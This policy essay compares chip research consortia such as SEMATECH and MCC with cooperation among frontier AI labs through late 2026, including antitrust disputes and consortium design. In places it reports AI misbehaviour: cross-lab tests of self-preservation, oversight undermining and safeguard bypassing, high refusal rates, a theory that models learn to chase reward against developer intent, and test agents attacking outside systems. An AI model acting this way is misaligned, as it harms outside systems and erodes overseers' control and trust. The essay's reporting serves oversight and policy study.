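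New York State offered public money to attract chip research to its university campus in Albany. SEMATECH formed a partnership with the university in 2003 and moved its headquarters there in 2007. It had run mainly on members' dues for only about six years before it began to rely on public support again. The state wanted jobs and investment in Albany, whereas Washington had wanted a stronger national industry, but both kinds of money reduced what SEMATECH's members had to pay.

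SEMATECH also recruited smaller companies that supplied equipment, materials and software. It kept adding members, including Toray and DISCO of Japan in 2013, until close to its end. But many small members could not replace the largest chip makers, which paid the most and would use most of the results.

By early 2015, industry analysts had heard that Intel was leaving SEMATECH. SemiWiki's *Rumor that Intel has quit Sematech confirmed by website?* could not confirm this, but noted that Intel was no longer listed as a member on SEMATECH's website. In June 2015 SEMATECH notified the government that UMC, Renesas, Qualcomm, Seagate, ON Semiconductor and several others had withdrawn, according to the Department of Justice (2015). The others included LSI, the successor to LSI Logic, which had evidently rejoined since leaving in 1992. Later that year the State University of New York's polytechnic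 institute absorbed what remained of SEMATECH.

SemiWiki's explanation was that the industry had become too concentrated. Pooling research made sense when there were 50 to 100 chip companies and few could afford long projects alone. By 2015, three or four giants could each spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a project, and the surviving equipment makers were large enough to do their own research and keep it to themselves.

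Chipmakers still funded research jointly after consolidation. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy shares in ASML and to contribute about €1.4 billion to its research, much of it on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints very fine circuits. They no longer needed a consortium to choose the supplier or collect the money. They also put their own money into a company whose machines they intended to buy, which SEMATECH's members had never done for GCA.

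### How MCC lost its members

MCC had four chief executives in about eleven years, and each new one tried to correct a problem left by the one before. MCC made its main shift toward spin-off companies under the third, Craig Fields, who became president in 1990.

MCC's private support had started to fall before Fields arrived, so it would be unfair to blame him for the decline. Werner, writing just after Fields resigned, says that in 1987 and 1988 shareholders began seriously questioning what they were getting for their money. By 1994 MCC was receiving more than $10 million a year from the government, which made up for only part of the loss. Werner liked much of what Fields did, but his dates make it hard to treat the spin-offs as the original cause.

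The threat that had brought MCC's members together had also disappeared, because Japan's Fifth Generation computer never became a serious competitor. Meanwhile, the market for large computers was shrinking, and several of MCC's founders were losing their main business. When a consortium's members sell similar products, many of them are likely to run short of money at the same time.

Mergers and sales of businesses changed who owned MCC. According to a Department of Justice notice published in February 1999, Raytheon had bought part of Hughes and was taking over Hughes's share in MCC, and SAIC was obtaining Bellcore's. The head of Control Data had first proposed MCC, but the company's successor, Ceridian, had transferred its share to General Dynamics. The new owners had acquired their shares as part of larger purchases, so they did not necessarily want the research.

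Fields's successor, John McRary, tried to choose projects more carefully. Several global companies wanted MCC to work on speech recognition and language, but American researchers had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them. McRary asked in Texas Monthly what difference "a few million bucks at MCC" would make, and preferred to study the field before starting a programme. MCC's budget had become too small for some of the problems its members most wanted to solve.

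MCC could still attract sponsors for particular projects. One, Carnot, had developed software for searching incompatible databases together. Tech Monitor reported that a regional telephone company hoped to use it to cut the time to set up a customer's service from about two weeks to one day. MCC followed Carnot with InfoSleuth, a project to find information across networks, and Raytheon and Schlumberger joined its second stage in 1998. Seven companies, including Intel, Nokia and Motorola, joined a project on cheap portable devices.

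These arrangements brought in money but gave companies little reason to support MCC between projects. Four associates, including NationsBank and Eastman Chemical, declined to rejoin at about the same time. In June 2000 MCC's board voted to dissolve it.

### SRC, imec and the National Semiconductor Technology Center

The SRC still exists. It pays universities to do the research, so it has never had to keep a large laboratory of its own busy, and it can award fewer new contracts if members cut their payments. Companies can also hire the students whose research they have helped to fund, a benefit that doesn't depend on any single result. Since the late 1990s the SRC has run groups of university centres jointly with DARPA, and the latest round began in 2023. But universities can't test a complete manufacturing process for a member, so the SRC could not have done most of SEMATECH's work.

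Imec began in Leuven, Belgium, in 1984 as a research centre funded by the regional government of Flanders. Companies pay to join its programmes and send engineers to work there. Partners in a programme share its general results, and a company can pay separately for work whose results it alone will own. Companies can therefore use the same expensive equipment for shared and private research. Rivals can take part without agreeing on imec's whole agenda or governing it together.

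Imec grew even though SemiWiki had suggested, in its article on Intel, that it might follow SEMATECH into decline. Its annual revenue passed €1 billion in 2024, most of it from companies. Chip makers were fewer and richer, but the machines needed for advanced research had become so expensive that even the largest companies gained from sharing them. Imec still receives substantial public money, so its history is poor evidence that a shared laboratory can survive on fees alone. European and Flemish authorities agreed to pay about €1.4 billion towards a new €2.5 billion production line for testing advanced chips, with companies such as ASML contributing the rest.

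The National Semiconductor Technology Center had the most public money of the three and lost its operator soonest. CSIS describes it as the part of the 2022 CHIPS Act that most closely resembled SEMATECH. President Biden's Commerce Department chose Natcast, a new non-profit, to run it. In October 2024 the department selected Albany, where SEMATECH had ended, for the centre's first research facility.

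In August 2025 the Commerce Department under President Trump reclaimed up to $7.4 billion that the previous administration had committed to Natcast. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Natcast a "slush fund" for that administration's supporters, and the department argued that officials had set it up illegally. Natcast rejected the accusations but soon laid off most of its staff. The department handed responsibility for the centre to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. In December 2025 the department announced a plan to invest up to $150 million of chip research money in xLight, a start-up developing light sources for lithography, in return for shares.

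Natcast's low membership fees made it easy for companies to join, but they could not have replaced the government's money. SEMATECH's members paid half its budget throughout the subsidy, so they had a strong reason to defend the programme in Washington and could keep it going when federal support ended. Natcast had barely begun its research when it lost its funding, so its collapse doesn't show whether the research plan was good.

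### What the lasting consortia had in common

The organizations that lasted longest offered members something that remained expensive to get alone. SEMATECH offered better equipment and agreement on when it would be needed, imec offers access to advanced machines, and the SRC offers university research and trained graduates. MCC's members had trouble naming a comparable benefit. SEMATECH lost its advantage when its largest members became rich enough to fund suppliers directly.

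The organizations that lasted longest also had more than one source of money. SEMATECH replaced federal funds with higher dues, foreign members and eventually help from New York State. The SRC and imec combine company and government funding. MCC also got government contracts, but they replaced only part of what its members had stopped paying. Natcast had almost no other source of money.

| Body | Main source of money at first | Later change | Outcome |
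|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | Members and the US government, equally | Higher dues, foreign members, state support | Absorbed by a university in 2015 |
| MCC | Members | Government contracts and single projects | Board voted to dissolve it in 2000 |
| SRC | Members | Joint programmes with government | Still operating |
| Imec | Flemish government | Mostly payments from companies | Still operating |
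| Natcast | US government | Government withdrew the money | Lost control of its centre in 2025 |

The successes and failures differ less in their willingness to change. CSIS credits SEMATECH's survival partly to its ability to change its programme, which is fair for the early years. But MCC changed direction under each new chief executive and kept losing support. SEMATECH's turn to equipment also displeased LSI Logic and Micron, and its international expansion nearly drove Motorola out. A new direction helps if the companies that pay most of the budget want it.

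A foreign threat seems more important for starting a consortium than for keeping one going. Ham and colleagues found that the VLSI Project, SEMATECH and Selete all began when a national industry believed it was in trouble. SEMATECH continued for many years after its members stopped fearing Japan, while MCC struggled to find another purpose its members shared.

Five bodies are too few to establish any of this firmly. Four yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a consortium has a foreign rival or a second source of money, give sixteen possible combinations, and most have no example here. The cases also overlap, since Motorola and AMD belonged to both MCC and SEMATECH, and the same slumps and mergers affected several bodies at once. All five worked on chips or computers, where companies could often agree years ahead on which technical problems they would face.

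## What rival AI labs have done together so far

Frontier AI labs have no counterpart to SEMATECH or MCC. They have not opened a shared laboratory or pooled a large research budget, and most of their cooperation concerns safety. The table sorts what they had done or proposed by early December 2026 into five types: joint research, testing, information exchange, standards, and restraint on development (agreeing to slow or hold back products or research).

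| Date | Activity | Companies | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, later Amazon and Meta | Standards |
| 2023 | A fund for outside safety researchers | The Forum's four founders, with philanthropists | Joint research |
| March 2025 | An agreement to share warnings about dangers | The Forum's members | Information exchange |
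| Summer 2025 | Tests of each other's models | OpenAI and Anthropic | Testing |
| 2025 and 2026 | Papers by researchers at rival labs | OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Joint research |
| September 12, 2026 | A proposal to limit the pace of progress together | Anthropic, with support from rivals' leaders | Restraint on development, and standards |
| September 2026 | A planned standards body | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Standards, perhaps testing |
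| September 29, 2026 | A safety accord with the White House | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company | Standards |
| December 5, 2026 | A joint statement on cryptography | Anthropic and OpenAI | Information exchange, with some restraint |

The chip consortia did versions of the first four, but they never agreed to slow down. The protection Congress gave joint research in 1984 did not cover agreements to do so.

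### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 as a non-profit that works on the safety of the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum holds workshops and publishes guidance on topics such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

In October 2023 the Forum's founders and several philanthropists announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety researchers. Of the Forum's work, this most resembles the SRC, which also pays outsiders to do research. But the fund is small, about the amount SEMATECH gave university centres every year.

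The Forum announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. If one lab discovers a way of wording requests that gets past its model's safeguards, the same wording may work on other companies' models. A warning lets those companies fix the problem before criminals find it, and the lab can give it without explaining how it trained its model. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how often members use the agreement or what they leave out.

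The Forum's members keep their main safety research in-house, and the Forum does not train models or run a joint laboratory. It is not a regulator and does not decide when a member may release a model.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models. In August they published separate reports, both titled *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025). Each lab used the interface that software developers use, with some of the safeguards outside the model relaxed so that testers could see how the model itself behaved. Neither needed the other's training data or the numerical weights that make up a model, which are among a lab's most valuable secrets.

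| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Subjects | Flattery, help with misuse, self-preservation, undermining of oversight | Conflicting instructions, attempts to bypass safeguards, false statements, deception |
| Some findings | o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests | Claude handled conflicting instructions well but did less well against some attempts to bypass its safeguards |

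OpenAI also found that the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its tests for false statements, so they made fewer false statements but were less useful. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. A company that counted only errors would have preferred Claude, even though OpenAI's models might have given more correct answers, so it helped companies to have a rival's test as well as their own.

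The results are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Each lab knew its own models better and had designed its tests around them, and newer models soon replaced the ones tested. The exercise did show that two close competitors could examine each other's products, and publish unflattering results under the companies' names, without a consortium. SEMATECH's members, by contrast, had compared their factories only on condition that no member could tell which figures belonged to which other company.

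Commercial rivalry between the labs continued. Wired reported in *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (2025) that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude that summer, accusing its staff of breaking the terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. A lab that relies on a rival's ordinary terms of service can lose access in a dispute unrelated to safety, so a permanent testing programme would need a separate agreement.

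### Papers written across company lines

Researchers at rival labs also write papers together. In July 2025 Korbak and colleagues, including some at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers urged developers to keep that reasoning readable so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour.

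A more technical example is *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026 by van der Weij and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety organisations Apollo Research and Redwood Research. It sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits spread through a model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings. One such strategy is to seek the reward itself. A model that has learned it may try to satisfy whoever or whatever is grading it, even when the developer wanted something else.

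A general theory of reinforcement learning is a good subject for precompetitive research because all the leading labs use the technique and the theory needn't reveal any company's training methods. Researchers can also write a paper together without dues, a board or a head office. But the companies have not promised to continue the work or use the results, and a few researchers cannot easily run experiments that need several labs' computers. Joint papers are therefore better evidence that the labs' researchers can work together than that their employers would pay for a shared programme.

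### The proposal to slow down together

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to increase its models' capabilities more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and during a test, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

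He proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it is keeping its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The second step combines two types of cooperation that antitrust law treats very differently. Competitors often write safety standards together, but an agreement to improve their products more slowly is close to the conduct that got American carmakers into trouble in the 1960s. Amodei recognised the problem and asked the government to mediate the labs' discussions or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google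 violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. But OpenAI did not join the request for a waiver, and Altman said the companies need not wait for an exemption or a new law. On September 15 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, disclosed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He compared the work to airlines' cooperation on safety. OpenAI said the same day that the work included creating a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The talks had started before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI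 Safety Standards Body*.

Lehane and Amodei may both have been right, since Lehane was describing safety work in general and Amodei also wanted to discuss the pace of development. Under President Obama, the government had already said companies could share information to defend against cyberattacks, but it had given no such assurance about slowing development.

A Senate bill would address only part of this. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, introduced in July by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. As described, it would protect companies that share information, but not an agreement about pace. By mid-September its supporters had folded it into the annual defence bill, a person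 familiar with the matter told Claims Journal, though the odds of any AI proposal passing before the end of the year were slim.

### How the administration responded

President Trump attacked the campaign for a slowdown on September 14 and called fears about AI's existential risks "a hoax". The next day Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of an antitrust exemption. He objected that the companies were also asking for regulation. New rules could keep smaller competitors out of the market, and an exemption would then let the companies already in it cooperate more freely. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reports that the attorney general, Todd Blanche, did not want to prejudge the question before consulting the rest of the administration.

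Washington was much friendlier to MCC's founders in 1983 than to Amodei, but they wanted help to do more research and could present it as an answer to Japan. Amodei was asking for help to do some things more slowly, which the administration thought would weaken the country against its rivals.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, six days after the essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of their competing products, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They want treble damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

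The complaint relies almost entirely on what the companies' leaders said in public. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer of an agreement, his rivals' replies as acceptance and Lehane's remarks as confirmation. They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, or object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

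The weakest part of the case is probably the claim that the labs made an agreement. Executives can endorse the same idea without promising one another anything, and a company may slow its work for its own reasons. Lehane confirmed that the three labs were cooperating on safety, but that doesn't require agreeing to delay models. The plaintiffs would also have to show a loss, and the companies had little time to slow anything in six days. But Altman made another public statement after the lawsuit began, telling the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down.

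The possible damages are large because the class of subscribers is large. If a jury decided that a slowdown had made each subscription worth $1 a month less, each subscriber would lose $12 over a year, and treble damages for ten million subscribers would be $360 million. These figures are invented, and it would be hard to prove how much better a model would have been without the alleged agreement. Even so, the threat of such damages could make other companies' lawyers cautious about joining talks in which the pace of AI development might come up. MCC's members faced a similar threat from a single plaintiffs' lawyer in 1983 and still went ahead with the consortium.

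### The planned standards body

The idea for the standards body became public on July 14, when Hassabis proposed an American-led one, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three labs to agree among themselves before the government did anything more. This account comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

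On September 24 The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Its planned work was to:

- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
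- turn the labs' existing voluntary promises into specific practices
- set qualifications for independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group thought the center had too few resources for the job.

The group's candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, Arati Prabhakar, who directed President Biden's science office, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR. 李 adds that the group had not yet approached everyone on the list. A respected outsider could help SAFA as Robert Noyce helped SEMATECH, although Noyce also had the advantage of coming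 from the industry.

In September, the companies had still not settled the terms of membership, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, found no description of any power to enforce the standards. The comparison with FINRA is misleading because most American brokers have to join FINRA by law, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A lab could decline to join a voluntary body, or leave when a standard became expensive.

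SAFA would also decide which models count as "frontier" and so need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, were not expected to be in the first group. Some people in the industry feared that they would have little say in standards that might later apply to them. Small chip makers had a similar complaint about SEMATECH, but a company outside SEMATECH could still sell its chips. The concern about SAFA is more serious because a company outside it might struggle to sell its models if customers or governments came to require SAFA's approval.

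The body's composition also affects its legal protection. The 2004 extension of the 1984 Act covers standards organisations that follow open and balanced procedures, but it does not protect the companies that take part in them. A body run by three market leaders would have trouble qualifying.

### The White House accord

On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies should set up:

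1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Zuckerberg and Huang, whose opposition had helped to stop a government-backed body, both signed. The accord therefore had a wider membership than the group that planned SAFA, and it included a chip supplier, Nvidia.

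The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei considered it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The companies did not agree to any limit on pace, so the accord did not advance Amodei's most contentious proposal. The accord also meant that some companies could end up with standards from three sources: the Frontier Model Forum, SAFA and the accord's own regular meetings.

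### Critics and antitrust experts

Some critics believe that the leading labs want to protect their position. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller AI company, called the plan "a cartel by another name", because the largest labs would write rules that their competitors had to follow. Dave Karpf accepts that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. A company in the lead loses less than its rivals if everyone slows down.

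Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they think the labs can hold suitably structured safety talks until Washington offers better leadership. The motive they suspect is hard to prove or rule out, since a sincere company and a self-interested one might ask for the same exemption. The terms are easier to judge. An exemption that covered only named dangers and let outsiders see what the companies discussed would be of little use to a cartel.

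Antitrust specialists mostly agree that the labs don't need an exemption. For the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on November 17, the business lobby asked a group of them how the law should treat an agreement among AI companies to slow or coordinate new capabilities. Their answers fell into several groups:

- Some thought existing law was enough. One suggested that a standards organisation could deal with safety within it, and another preferred direct regulation of AI.
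- The most common answer was that the government should not grant an exemption but should explain what it would allow, for example through the Justice Department's business reviews.
- One wanted guidance because the Supreme Court's 1978 decision on professional engineers may prevent courts from weighing safety against competition at all.
- At least one thought explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance, to avoid a "slippery slope".

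The Chamber does not name the experts it quotes, so readers cannot check whether any of them have clients in the industry. Guidance would also help less than the most common answer suggests, because it might persuade a judge but would not stop private lawsuits like *Buist*.

### From joint pacing to separate steps

By late November Amodei was putting more weight on legislation and on what Anthropic could do alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a controlled pace of development. If a law set the same limits for every lab, the labs would not need to agree on them privately, which would avoid much of the antitrust problem. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators, and it also delayed the main training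 of its next model by at least six weeks. A company that delays training on its own is not making an agreement with its competitors, but it has no assurance that they will wait.

Anthropic and OpenAI acted together again in December, on a narrower problem. Both had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps digital information secret, and had told the government. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency had asked them to pause this research. In their *Joint Statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on Recent Advances in Cryptography*, published on December 5, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

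Those safeguards limit what customers can do with the models, so the statement involves some restraint. But the two labs could identify the specific danger, and neither had to stop improving its products in general. The statement was therefore much easier to act on than a shared limit on the pace of AI development, which would affect everything a lab sells.

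## Designing an AI consortium from these precedents

Rival AI labs have tested each other's models and written papers together without a shared laboratory or a large common fund. Some people want them to go further and copy SEMATECH, or build something bigger. SEMATECH's experience is a good guide to choosing what a consortium should work on, but dues like SEMATECH's would not raise enough money from so few companies. Its experience also offers little help with agreements to slow a technology down.

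### Proposals for a SEMATECH or a CERN for AI

*A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership*, by Kevin Frazier in The Fulcrum, makes the most direct proposal. Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, argues that labs, universities and non-profits duplicate one another's work while basic AI research is in short supply. He proposes a narrow consortium that would share its results widely and close once it had finished its work. Companies would contribute substantial money of their own, and the government would not pick winners.

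These conditions address weaknesses in the earlier consortia. Companies that pay have a reason to stop useless projects, and a planned ending would avoid the open-ended subsidy that GAO criticised at SEMATECH. Frazier's list of research is less convincing because it includes both tests of what models can do, which rivals could share, and new kinds of AI beyond large language models, on which the labs would expect to compete.

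Frazier also overstates SEMATECH's financial return. He says Intel contributed $17 million in total and saved $300 million, or almost $18 for every dollar paid. But according to the press report that Irwin and Klenow cite, Intel paid about $17 million every year, and the savings figure is Intel's own estimate.

Sharing results widely would normally weaken a company's reason to help fund the research, since it could get the results free. This is less of a problem for safety research. A chip maker gained nothing when a competitor's factory improved, but an AI lab may gain when a competitor's model becomes safer, because a serious accident at one lab could bring distrust or new rules for the whole industry.

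*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explores a much larger project, in which the US government, its allies and Western AI companies would build computing clusters and train frontier models together. People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. The best argument for it is that several companies could share the next generation of computing infrastructure if it becomes too expensive for one, as chip makers share advanced machines at imec.

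The labs sell the models they train, so a joint training project would require them to share the knowledge they most want to protect. Large public projects can also be slow. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) notes that ITER, the international fusion project, is nine years behind schedule and that private start-ups are on track to overtake it. Governments might still want a joint project for reasons of control or security, but it would be a different kind of institution from SEMATECH.

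*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) suggests cooperation that fits the precedents better. Labs could run tests together, report incidents to each other, share computing power for safety work, and build models specifically for testing. Felstead thinks direct links between labs would allow more technical exchange and firmer commitments than the Frontier Model Forum does. A consortium for safety and security research could include most of these activities.

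### Why SEMATECH's dues would leave a gap

Suppose an AI consortium has a budget of $400 million a year, twice SEMATECH's original budget, and members and the government each pay half. Under SEMATECH's rule, each lab would owe 1% of its AI revenue, up to 15% of the members' half, or $30 million. A lab would reach that cap at $3 billion in AI revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all earn far more than that from AI, so each would pay $30 million.

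The table assumes that every member pays the maximum.

| Number of labs | Members pay | Missing from their half | Maximum needed to fill it | Public share of the budget if government fills it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $90 million | $110 million | 33.3% | 77.5% |
| 4 | $120 million | $80 million | 25% | 70% |
| 5 | $150 million | $50 million | 20% | 62.5% |
| 6 | $180 million | $20 million | 16.7% | 55% |

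If each lab pays at most 15% of the members' half of the budget, four labs can cover only 60% of that half. A smaller budget would not solve this problem, because the maximum payment would fall in proportion.

Raising the maximum dues is the simplest remedy. Four labs could each pay $50 million, which is only 0.125% of revenue for a lab that earns $40 billion. A departure would be harder to manage than the dues, because the consortium would lose $50 million in dues and $50 million in matching funds, a quarter of its budget. Motorola's $20 million a year was a smaller share of SEMATECH's budget, but the company still had considerable influence over SEMATECH when it gave notice in 1998.

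Requiring two years' notice before a lab leaves, as SEMATECH did, would help, since the departing lab would still owe $100 million. The members could also build up a reserve equal to one lab's annual dues. Each lab should have one vote regardless of what it pays, so that a large payer has no formal right to block the others.

More members would spread the risk. If the maximum stays at $30 million, four labs would need another $80 million, which sixteen other companies could provide at $5 million each. These could include cloud providers and large business users of AI. They would know how models fail in ordinary use, much as computer makers in SEMATECH knew what they needed from chips. But they would also want research on their own problems, and SEMATECH attracted few new American members on its original terms.

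Public money could fill the gap most quickly, but members would then care less about how the consortium spent its budget. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended that the National Semiconductor Technology Center follow imec's example by spending public money on central facilities in its first five years, relying more on participation fees in the next five, and taking on more paid work for companies after a decade. The plan made sense for expensive equipment, but the Commerce Department took back the money long before the first five years were over.

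Four labs would probably do best with a maximum of 25%, a few smaller members to build up the reserve, and a public share of no more than half. The public money should go first to equipment that members could keep running if the subsidy ended.

### What to count, and what to accept instead of cash

AI revenue is harder to define than chip revenue. Google and Meta use AI throughout businesses that earn most of their money from advertising. SEMATECH had a similar problem with computer makers and let them pay according to the value of the chips they bought. An AI consortium could base dues on members' spending on computing power.

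If a lab pays exactly 1% of its revenue and the other members see the payment, they can calculate its sales. Under the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, competitors may exchange such information only if the research reasonably requires it. An outside accountant could therefore place each company in a broad revenue band and show the other members only the band.

Labs might also offer computing time in place of cash. This would suit research that requires many experiments, but the members would have to agree on a price. As a hypothetical example, if a lab valued an hour of computing at $4 when the market price was $2, its $20 million contribution would be worth only $10 million. The consortium should accept computing time only at the market price, and only for experiments it has already approved.

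### Which work the labs could share

The conditions that separated SEMATECH's useful projects from its weaker ones also help identify which AI research might suit a consortium. One candidate is interpretability, methods for finding out how a model reaches its answers.

| Work | Do members need it? | Can they share it? | Who is ready to use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Yes | Mostly, but some tests involve knowledge of weapons | Safety teams, auditors and government testers |
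| Security of model weights | Yes | Common designs, but not details of a lab's own defences | Security teams and data-centre builders |
| Interpretability tools | Probably, in the long run | Yes, if researchers use openly available models | Research teams, but few product teams |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes, with identifying details removed | Safety and security teams |
| Training methods | Yes | Mostly not | Every lab, immediately |

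Training methods are a poor choice for a consortium because every lab could use them at once. A lab that found a cheaper way to train a model would be in the position AT&T was in at SEMATECH, when it would not give other members the manufacturing data for its memory chip.

Safety research can raise the same difficulty. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. This method can make a model safer, but it also makes the model perform better. A leading lab may therefore hesitate to share a safety method that would help its rivals catch up.

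"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" suggests checking whether joint work on a subject might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. The paper is about rival countries, and American companies have less reason to sabotage one another, but labs also risk helping a competitor and leaking secrets. It considers shared protocols and verification (ways to check a claim about an AI system) the most suitable subjects. A lab might use verification to prove that it had kept a promise without revealing how it trained its model.

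The Frontier Model Forum lists five areas of work on its website: biology, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, the security of AI itself, and companies' frameworks for managing risk. The labs have already found subjects they can discuss, mostly related to evaluation and security, but the list does not include training methods.

A first budget might give $160 million each to evaluation and security, $60 million to interpretability and university research, and $20 million to incident reports and administration. Interpretability would get a larger share than the 5% that SEMATECH gave universities, because interpretability research could eventually improve evaluations. But fewer users are waiting for it, and MCC's experience with Cyc is a reason not to make it the main programme.

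### What could play the part of equipment suppliers

SEMATECH succeeded after its members stopped trying to share their manufacturing processes and worked instead on machines they all bought. Its suppliers were mostly small and needed help. AI labs also buy much of what they need, but their biggest suppliers are far stronger. Felstead notes that TSMC has a near monopoly in making advanced chips, and ASML has one in the most advanced lithography. These companies do not need help, and a consortium of labs would have little power to change their plans.

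Secure data centres are a better match. Every lab has to stop thieves from copying its model weights, and can work with rivals on security without revealing its models to them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a task force of labs, government security experts and academics that is helping the research organisation RAND define SL-5, its highest level of security for AI models. It also proposes that government cybersecurity agencies attack labs' defences in controlled tests and tell the labs what to fix. The government would then contribute knowledge that the labs could not buy, as well as money.

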